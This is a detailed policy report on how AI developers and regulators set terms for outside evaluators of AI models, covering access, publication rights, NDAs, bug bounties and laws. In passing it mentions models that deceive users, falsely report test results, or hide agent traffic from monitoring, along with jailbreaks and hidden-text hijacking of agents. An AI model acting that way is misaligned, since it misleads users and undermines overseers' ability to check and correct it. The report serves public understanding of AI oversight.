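Transluce published the fullest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated November 13, says that Transluce staff will get privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases.

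Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access. OpenAI doesn't have to agree, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI has to approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a developer that applied them loosely could keep out someone who had criticized it, because "confidentiality" could cover almost any worry about what a person might say.

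Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that remain internal. For example, if its staff found that an internal model often deceived its users, while the released models did not, the public report would have to omit that result.

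The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the committee, and can go to the committee directly if necessary. People with authority over OpenAI would therefore learn about the deceptive internal model even if the public didn't. How much this helps depends on what the committee does with the report, and the public might never find out.

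### The attestation rule

The most unusual term bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for two days during a training run. Apollo can look for a gap in the system's records and publish any it finds. If it can't see those records, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

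OpenAI has a reasonable case for such a rule. The engineer might be wrong or repeating a rumor from another team. People may also talk more freely over lunch if a casual remark can't appear in a public report. Checking a claim against records is good practice anyway.

But the rule gives OpenAI the most control when Apollo depends most on what people say. Some important facts, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning, leave no record, and others are in records that Apollo isn't allowed to read. When Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI also learns that somebody has talked, and in a small team that might be enough to identify the person.

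NPR reports that OpenAI has also approved a list of employees who may talk to Apollo, and that if anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who isn't on the list therefore couldn't discuss a serious concern with the assessors privately. This may be the largest practical difference between an embedded assessor and a colleague.

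If OpenAI confirms accurate facts even when they are awkward, the rule will mainly filter out mistakes. If it often declines, readers will see this in Apollo's reports, provided that Apollo can say what each refusal was about. Readers would learn far more from "OpenAI declined to confirm whether its monitoring ran throughout training" than from "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement."

### OpenAI's power to request delays

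OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. It groups publication with "responsible disclosure periods", the software security term for the time allowed to repair a flaw. The September principles had already provided for such delays.

Delaying publication to allow time for repairs makes sense for a security flaw, but it would do much less for the public if Transluce found that one of OpenAI's tests missed a common form of deception. OpenAI could write a better test during the delay, and the first public account could then describe the problem as already solved.

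The word "request" doesn't make clear whether an assessor may refuse. Transluce expects that requests for redactions could constrain what it publishes, which suggests it can't simply ignore them. If requests for delay are binding too, OpenAI has a temporary veto over publication. The strength of that veto depends on how long a delay can last and whether OpenAI can ask for another.

An evaluator may find even an optional delay hard to refuse. Transluce's pilot should finish around mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalized the details. OpenAI could therefore be reading the first report while it decides how much access to grant for the second. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this, and short pilots are a normal way to begin. But an evaluator waiting for that decision has an obvious reason to agree to a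 delay of a few weeks.

### Compared with OpenAI's terms a year earlier

The new agreements give evaluators considerably more freedom than OpenAI's old terms, which it described in November 2025. At that time, most outside testers examined a model shortly before release.

| Subject | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to publish | OpenAI reviewed and approved publications | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
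| Unfavorable findings | The contract excerpts had no rule against blocking them | OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable |
| Results from unreleased models | Confidential unless OpenAI gave permission | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Terms of the agreement | Confidential in one contract excerpt | Apollo and Transluce can explain their conditions publicly |
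| Payment | OpenAI offered money or credits, never dependent on results | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |

The largest change is that OpenAI can no longer block a paper by not replying, because it must now identify what it wants removed. As recently as June 2026, its communications and legal team had to approve METR's summary of a model evaluation.

The right to describe the terms may prove nearly as valuable. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considered them essential to the pilot. Most of the criticism of OpenAI's agreements in November used facts that the assessors had published about their own restrictions. If the terms themselves had been confidential, as in the older excerpt, critics would have had much less information.

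The treatment of unreleased models changed less than anything else, at least for Transluce. This is the most important exception because risks during internal use were a main argument for embedding evaluators.

This comparison is imperfect because OpenAI reproduced language from its contracts in 2025, while the 2026 terms come from announcements that paraphrase the agreements. A paraphrase can leave out an exception, so the new agreements may be somewhat better or worse than they look.

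### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. Von Arx thinks this matters because employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An evaluator who doesn't know about a problem can't ask for documents about it, but might come across it in engineers' discussions.

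Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises from September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He took this as a sign that the company might be backing away from that pledge. But he thought people should be glad that OpenAI had picked credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to.

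Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote that its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is the most telling evidence because Transluce had no obvious reason to understate its access and good reason not to annoy OpenAI just before the work began.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and obtain statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for testing important safety claims.

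This is a fair defense of starting with a pilot, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because an employee doesn't have to ask the company's permission before each new conversation. As of November, OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised, although it had given outsiders more than they had a year before. The follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 will be an early sign of whether the first phase was a step toward the pledge or a replacement for it.

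### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google and Meta accepted some of the same terms when they took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They could approve which non-public information METR disclosed, but they could not approve its conclusions. They also let METR read their internal models' reasoning and told it how fast they were progressing.

METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, without waiting for a company to release a model. Repeating it would be a useful test, because Google and Meta would have to decide whether to accept the same terms after seeing what METR wrote the first time.

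Microsoft and xAI did not participate. METR lists both as having published frontier safety policies, but such a policy describes what a company intends to do about its own risks and doesn't give evaluators a right to publish. Both companies may have undisclosed agreements with evaluators.

### The five terms in each agreement

In the table, "not public" means that the announcements and news reports discussed above don't give the term, though the two sides may have agreed on one. "Partial" means that the agreement covers some of the term.

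The entries for lost access are the weakest. None of the announcements includes a promise to invite an evaluator back after an unfavorable report, and Apollo's and Transluce's pilots both have end dates. The announcements also don't specify the number of days for review.

| Agreement | Right to publish | Short review on limited grounds | No loss of access for unfavorable results | Study plan fixed in advance | Disclosure of sponsorship |
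|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Yes: no veto | Partial: redactions only, but broad in the November report; length not public | Not public | Not public | Yes: METR disclosed no payment and free tokens |
| Anthropic and its other evaluators | Partial: more limited than METR's | Not public | Not public | Not public | SecureBio discloses funding in its own reports; otherwise not public |
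| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Partial: two reports, but the attestation rule applies | Partial: no redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable; OpenAI can request delays | Not public | Partial: four claims agreed in advance | Partial: OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures |
| OpenAI and METR | Partial: independent publication with redactions | Partial: redaction of confidential information; OpenAI can request delays | Not public | No: METR can revise its priorities within the agreed training run | Partial: OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures |
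| OpenAI and Transluce | Partial: editorial control, but no results on internal-only models | Partial: redaction of any non-public information; length not public | Not public: follow-up intended but not finalized | Partial: subject agreed in advance | Yes: no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Partial: some findings, mainly for internal use | Partial: redaction of confidential information; OpenAI can request delays | Not public | Not public | Partial: OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures |
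| Google and Meta, in METR's joint report | Yes: no approval of conclusions | Partial: approval of non-public information; length not public | Not public | Not public | Yes: METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Microsoft | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Partial: METR disclosed access and free tokens |

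## Terms offered to academics and independent researchers

Few researchers can negotiate with a developer the way METR or Apollo Research can, so most accept standard terms or go without access. Standard terms often give researchers more freedom to publish than an embedded evaluator has, but they cover only the public product and let the developer end access fairly easily.

### Credits for testing public models

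OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives approved applicants up to $1,000 in API credits, which last 12 months and work only on publicly available models. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an active affiliation with a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research, and must be based in a country where OpenAI offers its API. The affiliation requirement excludes people who work alone. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and considers how well each proposal fits its research priorities.

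The full grant would give the university team about 33 cents for each of its 3,000 runs, which may not cover a long programming task. OpenAI doesn't extend expired credits, and researchers who change universities can't transfer theirs. Anyone who needs more credits has to apply again and can describe their progress so far. Nothing suggests that OpenAI turns down critics who reapply, but a team with an early result that embarrasses OpenAI might hesitate to mention it, because the company decides on the next grant.

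Researchers don't need OpenAI's approval to publish. Its *Sharing & publication policy* says "we welcome research publications" and asks researchers to report safety and security problems immediately. When a paper concerns security or misuse, OpenAI "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". That could mean fixing a flaw or closing the account of the researcher who found it. An older version of the policy said that advance notice of a paper was "not required". The newer version drops this statement. The omission doesn't create a duty to give notice, but it removes a useful reassurance.

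The bigger risk comes from the usage policies, which bind researchers in the program like any other customer. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited "circumventing our safeguards", which fairly describes many safety tests. OpenAI can therefore approve a project without authorizing the tests it needs. In the program's FAQ, OpenAI tells researchers who suspect that their work got them banned to appeal through its help center. It promises no deadline or independent reviewer, and its *Usage policies* (2025) already let any customer appeal.

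Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free API credits for research on safety and alignment, but no access to "nonpublic or experimental models". Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes monthly reviews and thousands of applications a month, so many applicants probably get nothing.

Google and Meta have helped researchers in other ways. Adan and colleagues list Google Cloud's and Microsoft's academic programs among those available in Africa. Such programs help pay for computing, which is different from permission to attack Google's models. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models.

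### Larger grants for using AI in science

The most generous offers go to scientists who use AI as a tool rather than to people who test it. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promises free access for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) offers eligible labs free standard accounts under the company's ordinary commercial terms.

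Anthropic's AI for Science program gives up to $50,000 in credits per project, 50 times OpenAI's maximum for safety research. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that any researcher can apply, but the program's rules exclude legal residents of several countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

Anthropic's program rules, dated August 25, 2026, allow it to cancel or change the program "in its sole discretion" (Anthropic, 2026). Participants can't bring a claim over a cancellation. They also give up, as far as the law allows, the right to seek an injunction, a court order that could restore their access. Anthropic limits its liability to the value of the credits or $1,000, whichever is less, so a lab that lost a $50,000 grant could recover at most 2% of it.

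The rules don't require researchers to get approval for papers or to disclose the credits. Yet Anthropic may use researchers' names and photographs in its advertising forever. A journal or university may require disclosure, but otherwise the company can publicize its support for a scientist whose papers never mention that support.

### Three groups with better terms

In 2026 Anthropic offered much stronger publication rights to three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, that studied how people use Claude. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the company could review their work on only four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The agreements explicitly allow the groups to publish findings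 that are "inconvenient for Anthropic".

Accuracy is the loosest of the four grounds, but Anthropic seems to have applied it narrowly. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of its analysis tool and left the conclusions to the researchers. Anthropic also wrote that an unflattering finding about how people use Claude is "a research result, not a privacy harm", which makes it harder for the company to object to such findings on privacy grounds later.

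Anthropic had more control over the data. The researchers never saw any conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one, software grouped the answers into categories, and Anthropic's staff checked every category before sharing it. The staff removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study, mostly to hide how users had got around safeguards, and explained each decision. They also dropped all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading categories. They may well have been right, but the Oxford group could not check.

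Anthropic published the data each group received, so others can check the analysis but not the original sorting. It chose the three groups partly because it already knew and trusted them. That is sensible for a pilot, but it means nobody without a connection to Anthropic could have got these terms. Anthropic has since invited other researchers to register their interest and is considering whether it can expand the program.

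### Bug bounties and confidentiality

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws. It can give researchers clear permission to attack a system, but they often have to give up the right to discuss what they find.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems. For example, it covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks someone's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, but OpenAI runs separate private programs for some of them.

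OpenAI runs a private program that offers rewards for a "universal" jailbreak that defeats its safeguards against biological misuse. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) listed what its NDA covered: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and said that accepted applicants "will sign a NDA".

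OpenAI has a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, since it might help someone make a weapon. But an NDA that covers all findings also covers harmless facts, such as whether anyone succeeded, how long it took and whether OpenAI fixed the weakness. A narrower agreement could keep the prompts and answers secret while letting researchers publish those facts once the weakness is fixed.

Researchers who study jailbreaks through OpenAI's private program have permission to run the attacks, but OpenAI controls what they can say about them. If they use an ordinary account instead, they can publish without permission but may lose the account for running the tests.

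The May 7, 2026 version of Anthropic's public bounty program covers flaws in the company's code and infrastructure. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, though Anthropic asks people to report safety problems by email. Participants must not reveal that a flaw exists "until you have received written confirmation from us". Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for the confirmation. It says it supports researchers' right to disclose flaws and only wants to coordinate the timing, but under these terms researchers cannot publish if Anthropic never sends the confirmation.

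Invited testing can be just as restrictive. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026) describes a network of outside red teamers that OpenAI selects and assigns to projects, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic first made testers of its Claude Mythos Preview model sign agreements that stopped them from sharing findings, but later relaxed the restriction. A blanket NDA was evidently not essential, even for a model that Anthropic considered too risky to release widely.

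### HackerOne's safe harbor

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research.

According to HackerOne (2026), an organization that adopts its safe harbor for AI research promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them over authorized work. The promises cover only AI systems that the organization owns or controls.

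HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* covers the kind of work that ordinary security policies leave out, such as testing a model's behavior, unintended outputs, and robustness, and looking for ways around its safety measures. HackerOne also says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

The safe harbor has three weaknesses. Organizations have to opt in, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for traditional security research by default in new programs. Adopting it doesn't change which systems a program covers, so a company could display the badge while its bounty excluded the model a researcher wanted to test. Its "limited exemptions" from the terms of service may not stop a company from suspending a researcher's account.

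It is also unclear whether any leading developer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any adopters. The AI safe harbor field is blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty. It is also blank in the record of an older program that Anthropic had just closed (Anthropic, 2026), although that record does show the traditional safe harbor. Anthropic probably hadn't adopted the AI version by then. In its own safe harbor, Anthropic promises not to sue people who act in good faith "in our sole determination", the kind of one-sided judgment HackerOne advises against.

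### How the terms compare

In the table, "no rule" means that the published terms don't address the subject.

| Arrangement | Who can get it | What they can study | Publication | How access can end | Duty to disclose sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Approved researchers with an affiliation | Public models, with up to $1,000 in credits | No approval needed | After 12 months, or by suspension | No rule |
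| Anthropic AI for Science | Approved researchers outside excluded countries | Scientific questions, with up to $50,000 in credits | No rule | When Anthropic chooses | No rule |
| Anthropic usage-data pilot | Three groups that Anthropic chose | Summaries of conversations | Free, after review on four grounds | At the end of the study | Not public |
| OpenAI biological bounty | Approved applicants | Safeguards on specified models | NDA | Not public | Not public |
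| Anthropic bug bounty | Most people, except those under sanctions | Code and infrastructure | After written confirmation | Anthropic can change the policy at any time | No rule |
| Embedded assessments | A few invited organizations | Some internal models, records and systems | Usually free, with redactions and some exceptions | No public promise of renewal | Varies |

An embedded evaluator accepts limits on publication in return for seeing things that outsiders could not otherwise see. Participants in the biological bounty accept a stricter limit and may see little more than a paying customer does. They get permission to attack the model and a chance at a large reward, but the public gets no independent report.

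### Who gets access at all

Access often depends on where researchers work and whom they know. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre argued that people with less standing fear losing their accounts, and that companies explicitly permit risky tests only through selective programs.

Standing can also affect who keeps access when a company restricts it. After a US government order in 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model from the public, at least for a time. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that some of the roughly 200 organizations Anthropic had selected for a security project could still use Mythos Preview.

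Adan and colleagues examine these inequalities in Africa. They cite a United Nations Development Programme estimate that only 5% of people working in AI there have adequate computing resources, and research showing that people who use less widely supported languages pay more for each useful answer from a model. A $1,000 grant would therefore buy fewer useful tests in such a language than in English. Local money also buys less API access if the currency falls against the dollar.

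Researchers can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. In a 2025 exercise run by several government AI institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. They co-authored the report, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove Kenya couldn't have run them. But a team that only supplies the questions depends on someone else to run them on the next model.

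Adan and colleagues count philanthropic grants as resources that an evaluator controls, and developers' credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because a developer can withdraw them at its discretion. Funders could therefore protect small teams by giving them cash to buy API access. The developer could still close a team's account, but the team could spend its remaining money on testing another company's model.

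### What open-weight models can and cannot show

Researchers don't need any of these programs if a model's weights are public. They can download the model, run it on their own computers and keep the same version for as long as they like. The developer can't read their test questions, replace the model halfway through the study or suspend them for an awkward result. Researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations, or retrain it to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

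The license may still restrict some uses, and large models need expensive hardware. A team that rents the hardware depends on a cloud company instead of the developer. This is usually an improvement because most cloud companies have less reason to care about the result, though some, such as Google, also develop their own models.

The university team could give its 300 programming tasks to an open-weight model and publish the rate of false reports without anyone's permission. Other researchers could repeat the test on the same version. The study would show that the problem exists and that the team's method can detect it, which might strengthen a later request for access to a closed model. But the rate might be different in a closed model with different training, so the team couldn't use its result to tell that model's customers what to expect.

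Researchers who test the weights also learn little about the product built around them. A company may add filters, monitoring and hidden instructions, so two companies can offer the same model with very different safeguards. The weights don't come with the training data or the emails in which staff discussed whether to release the model.

A developer's internal practices are the hardest thing for outsiders to study independently. For example, the setting that hid an agent's traffic from Anthropic's monitoring was part of Anthropic's own infrastructure, so nobody could have found it by testing another company's public weights. To investigate a problem like that, an outsider still needs the developer's consent or a legal right to demand access.

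## What laws and regulators require

A law can force a developer to give outsiders access, but most AI laws so far only require the developer to hire an evaluator to check its work. A developer can meet that requirement even if the contract forbids the evaluator to publish anything, so the public may never see the results.

Suppose a law requires the developer of the coding model to commission a test before launch, and the developer hires the three university researchers. If the law requires nothing else, the contract determines who learns that the model misreports one test run in five. If the law also requires a report to a regulator, the regulator will know, but customers may not. Customers can count on seeing the figure only if the law requires publication or bars the developer from blocking it.

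### The EU's Code of Practice before a model's release

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and stricter ones for the most advanced models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns the stricter rules into specific commitments. Appendix 3.5 requires developers that sign the Code to have independent external evaluators test a model as part of the risk assessment, in addition to the developers' own tests.

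The developer has to give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the test, access can include the model's reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. By comparison, METR sent OpenAI its preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten days after receiving one of the versions it tested. Without the evaluators' permission, the developer can't store or analyze their questions and the model's answers, which reduces the risk that it will train on them.

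A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is no riskier than a suitable existing one, judged partly by benchmark scores. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, because it normally outperforms its predecessor. A developer is also exempt if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. This exemption is easier to abuse, because Appendix 3.5 has no explicit rule that the contract on offer must be reasonable. A developer that insisted on a veto might claim the exemption after every serious evaluator had refused to sign. It would still have to justify this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

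Appendix 3.5 gives evaluators no right to publish. The Code's definition of "independent external" offers them limited protection, because it requires that an evaluator be free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions, "including through contractual safeguards". A contract that let the developer rewrite a conclusion would therefore seem to break the Code, but one that only kept the report secret might not.

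The findings should at least reach the AI Office. The developer normally has to send the office a report by launch, with all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the model's systemic risks and a description of the access that outside evaluators had. Only national security laws justify redactions in this report. The developer has to publish only a summary without sensitive commercial information, and only where publication is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

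### The Code after release

Evaluators have much better protection once a model is on the market. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires the developer to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, that version's chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators and must not take "legal or technical retaliation" against them for their tests or for publishing what they find.

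Technical retaliation presumably includes suspending an account, so the measure covers both kinds of safe harbor. Evaluators lose this protection if they intentionally disrupt the service, break EU law in handling confidential user data, put public safety at significant risk, or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. These conditions are more specific than a company's own judgment of who acted in good faith, but the measure doesn't say who settles disputes about them.

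The Code also sets a number of days for review, which none of the six main proposals does. A developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code doesn't list grounds for delays within the 30 days, so a developer could apparently hold back a figure for the full six weeks because it is embarrassing.

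The university team couldn't have used Measure 3.5 for its original study, because the model was unreleased. The team could apply after launch, but it would have to connect false test reports to a systemic risk. It might argue that a model that deceives its users could also evade human control, one of the risks the Code lists.

A developer's decision not to invite a critic back is harder to challenge. The developer could give access to an adequate number of other evaluators and say it had not retaliated against anyone. The critic could at least compare the decision with the published selection criteria.

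### Who has to follow the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory, so it has to satisfy the Act in some other way and hasn't made the Code's promises to evaluators.

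Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaking the Act, while a signatory that breaks the Code mainly loses its easiest way of proving that it complies with the Act. The developer makes its commitments to the Commission rather than to evaluators, so an evaluator who suffered retaliation could complain to the AI Office but probably couldn't sue the developer for breaking the Code.

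The Code requires evaluators to have no "financial dependence" on the developer but doesn't define the phrase. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July 15, to help the AI Office develop requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications. Those requirements could be strict enough to exclude Apollo Research, which charges developers for its work, or loose enough to admit a firm with only one customer.

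The workshop did not cover the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Commission can demand model access for these experts, so they don't need the developer's invitation. But they work for the Commission, and Article 92 doesn't guarantee that their report will be public.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, another EU law, protects both access and publication. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, once the Commission has designated them as "very large". Researchers who want non-public data from one of these services apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, not to the company.

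Under Article 40, the regulator approves researchers who belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research and can keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the company's efforts to reduce them. Finally, they must commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time, whereas a developer's contract may give access only to researchers who agree not to publish.

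The regulator then sends the company a request for the data. The company has 15 days to ask for a change, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if providing access would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Only the regulator can end the researchers' access, which it can do if they stop meeting the conditions. Article 40 gives the company no right to review the paper, though the researchers' duties to protect confidential and personal data still limit what they can publish.

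A delegated act, a more detailed regulation the Commission adopted under the main law, took effect on October 29, 2025. It created a central online portal for applications and a process for mediating disputes. It also requires companies to describe the data they hold, which helps with the problem Wagner saw in the Meta election study, where academics didn't know what to request.

The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which Article 40 covers in a separate paragraph.

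Article 40 covers some AI services, although it was not written for them. The AI answers in Google Search, for example, are part of a search engine that the Commission has designated. In January 2026 the Commission used the same law to open an investigation into how X had deployed the Grok chatbot. A standalone chatbot comes under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well over the threshold for designation, but the duties don't apply unless the Commission designates it.

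Article 40 would require even a designated chatbot company to provide only data about its service. Researchers could ask how often its answers sent users to dangerous medical advice, but the article would probably not help the university team test an unreleased coding model. Article 40 is therefore more useful as a template for a future AI law than as a substitute for an access agreement.

### California and Illinois

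Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three US state laws on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to assess those risks. Neither law requires an audit, so the developer decides how much outside assessment to promise. Penalties go up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York.

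Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed on July 7, 2026, is the first US law to require outside audits of AI developers. The requirement applies to developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 1, 2028, they must hire a third party every year to check whether they have complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency.

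This audit checks compliance and may not involve any new tests of the model. If the developer of the coding model promised in its framework to check every new version for attempts to deceive its operators, and then skipped a version, the auditor should report this but has no duty to run the missing test.

The developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, for example, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic, but the rule wouldn't stop it from auditing OpenAI, Anthropic's direct rival. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. The auditor's report has to list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

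The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. In return, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, forbid copying, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to defend a finding that is disputed later.

The developer, not the auditor, publishes the report, and must post a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions" on its website within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. These grounds are narrower than Amodei's because they don't separately cover information that is merely commercially sensitive.

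An unfavorable audit should reach the public within a month, which is more than most access agreements guarantee. But the developer decides what counts as a trade secret, and the state attorney general sees the report with the same redactions. If the developer removed a sentence about a skipped test, the auditor might be the only outsider who knew and might not be allowed to disclose it. The law doesn't stop the auditor from negotiating a right to comment on redactions. It forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, so a summary that hid a serious failure could be a violation.

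A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish a compliant report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales, and the share is much smaller for the largest developers. Only the attorney general can sue, so an auditor has no claim under the law if the developer replaces it after a bad report. The law's whistleblower protections cover only the developer's employees, so they don't protect the auditor either.

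The law firm Latham & Watkins advises developers to prepare security protocols now and write them into their agreements with auditors well before 2028. Developers' lawyers may therefore produce the first standard contracts for AI audits, while evaluators still have no template of their own.

### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the main commitment is voluntary. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) as signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Meta signed the Accord but not the EU's Code, while Microsoft did the reverse.

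The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
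| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may begin work with little to audit against. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The timetable also doesn't require anyone to publish their reports. A company could meet the hiring deadline by giving an auditor a confidential assignment on December 31, even if it never released any information about the audit.

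There is no penalty for missing a deadline either. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the agreement is "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it, though it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the administration's terms to the companies as "police yourselves". Public deadlines are still of some use, because journalists can ask each company in January whom it hired and on what terms.

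### Federal bills

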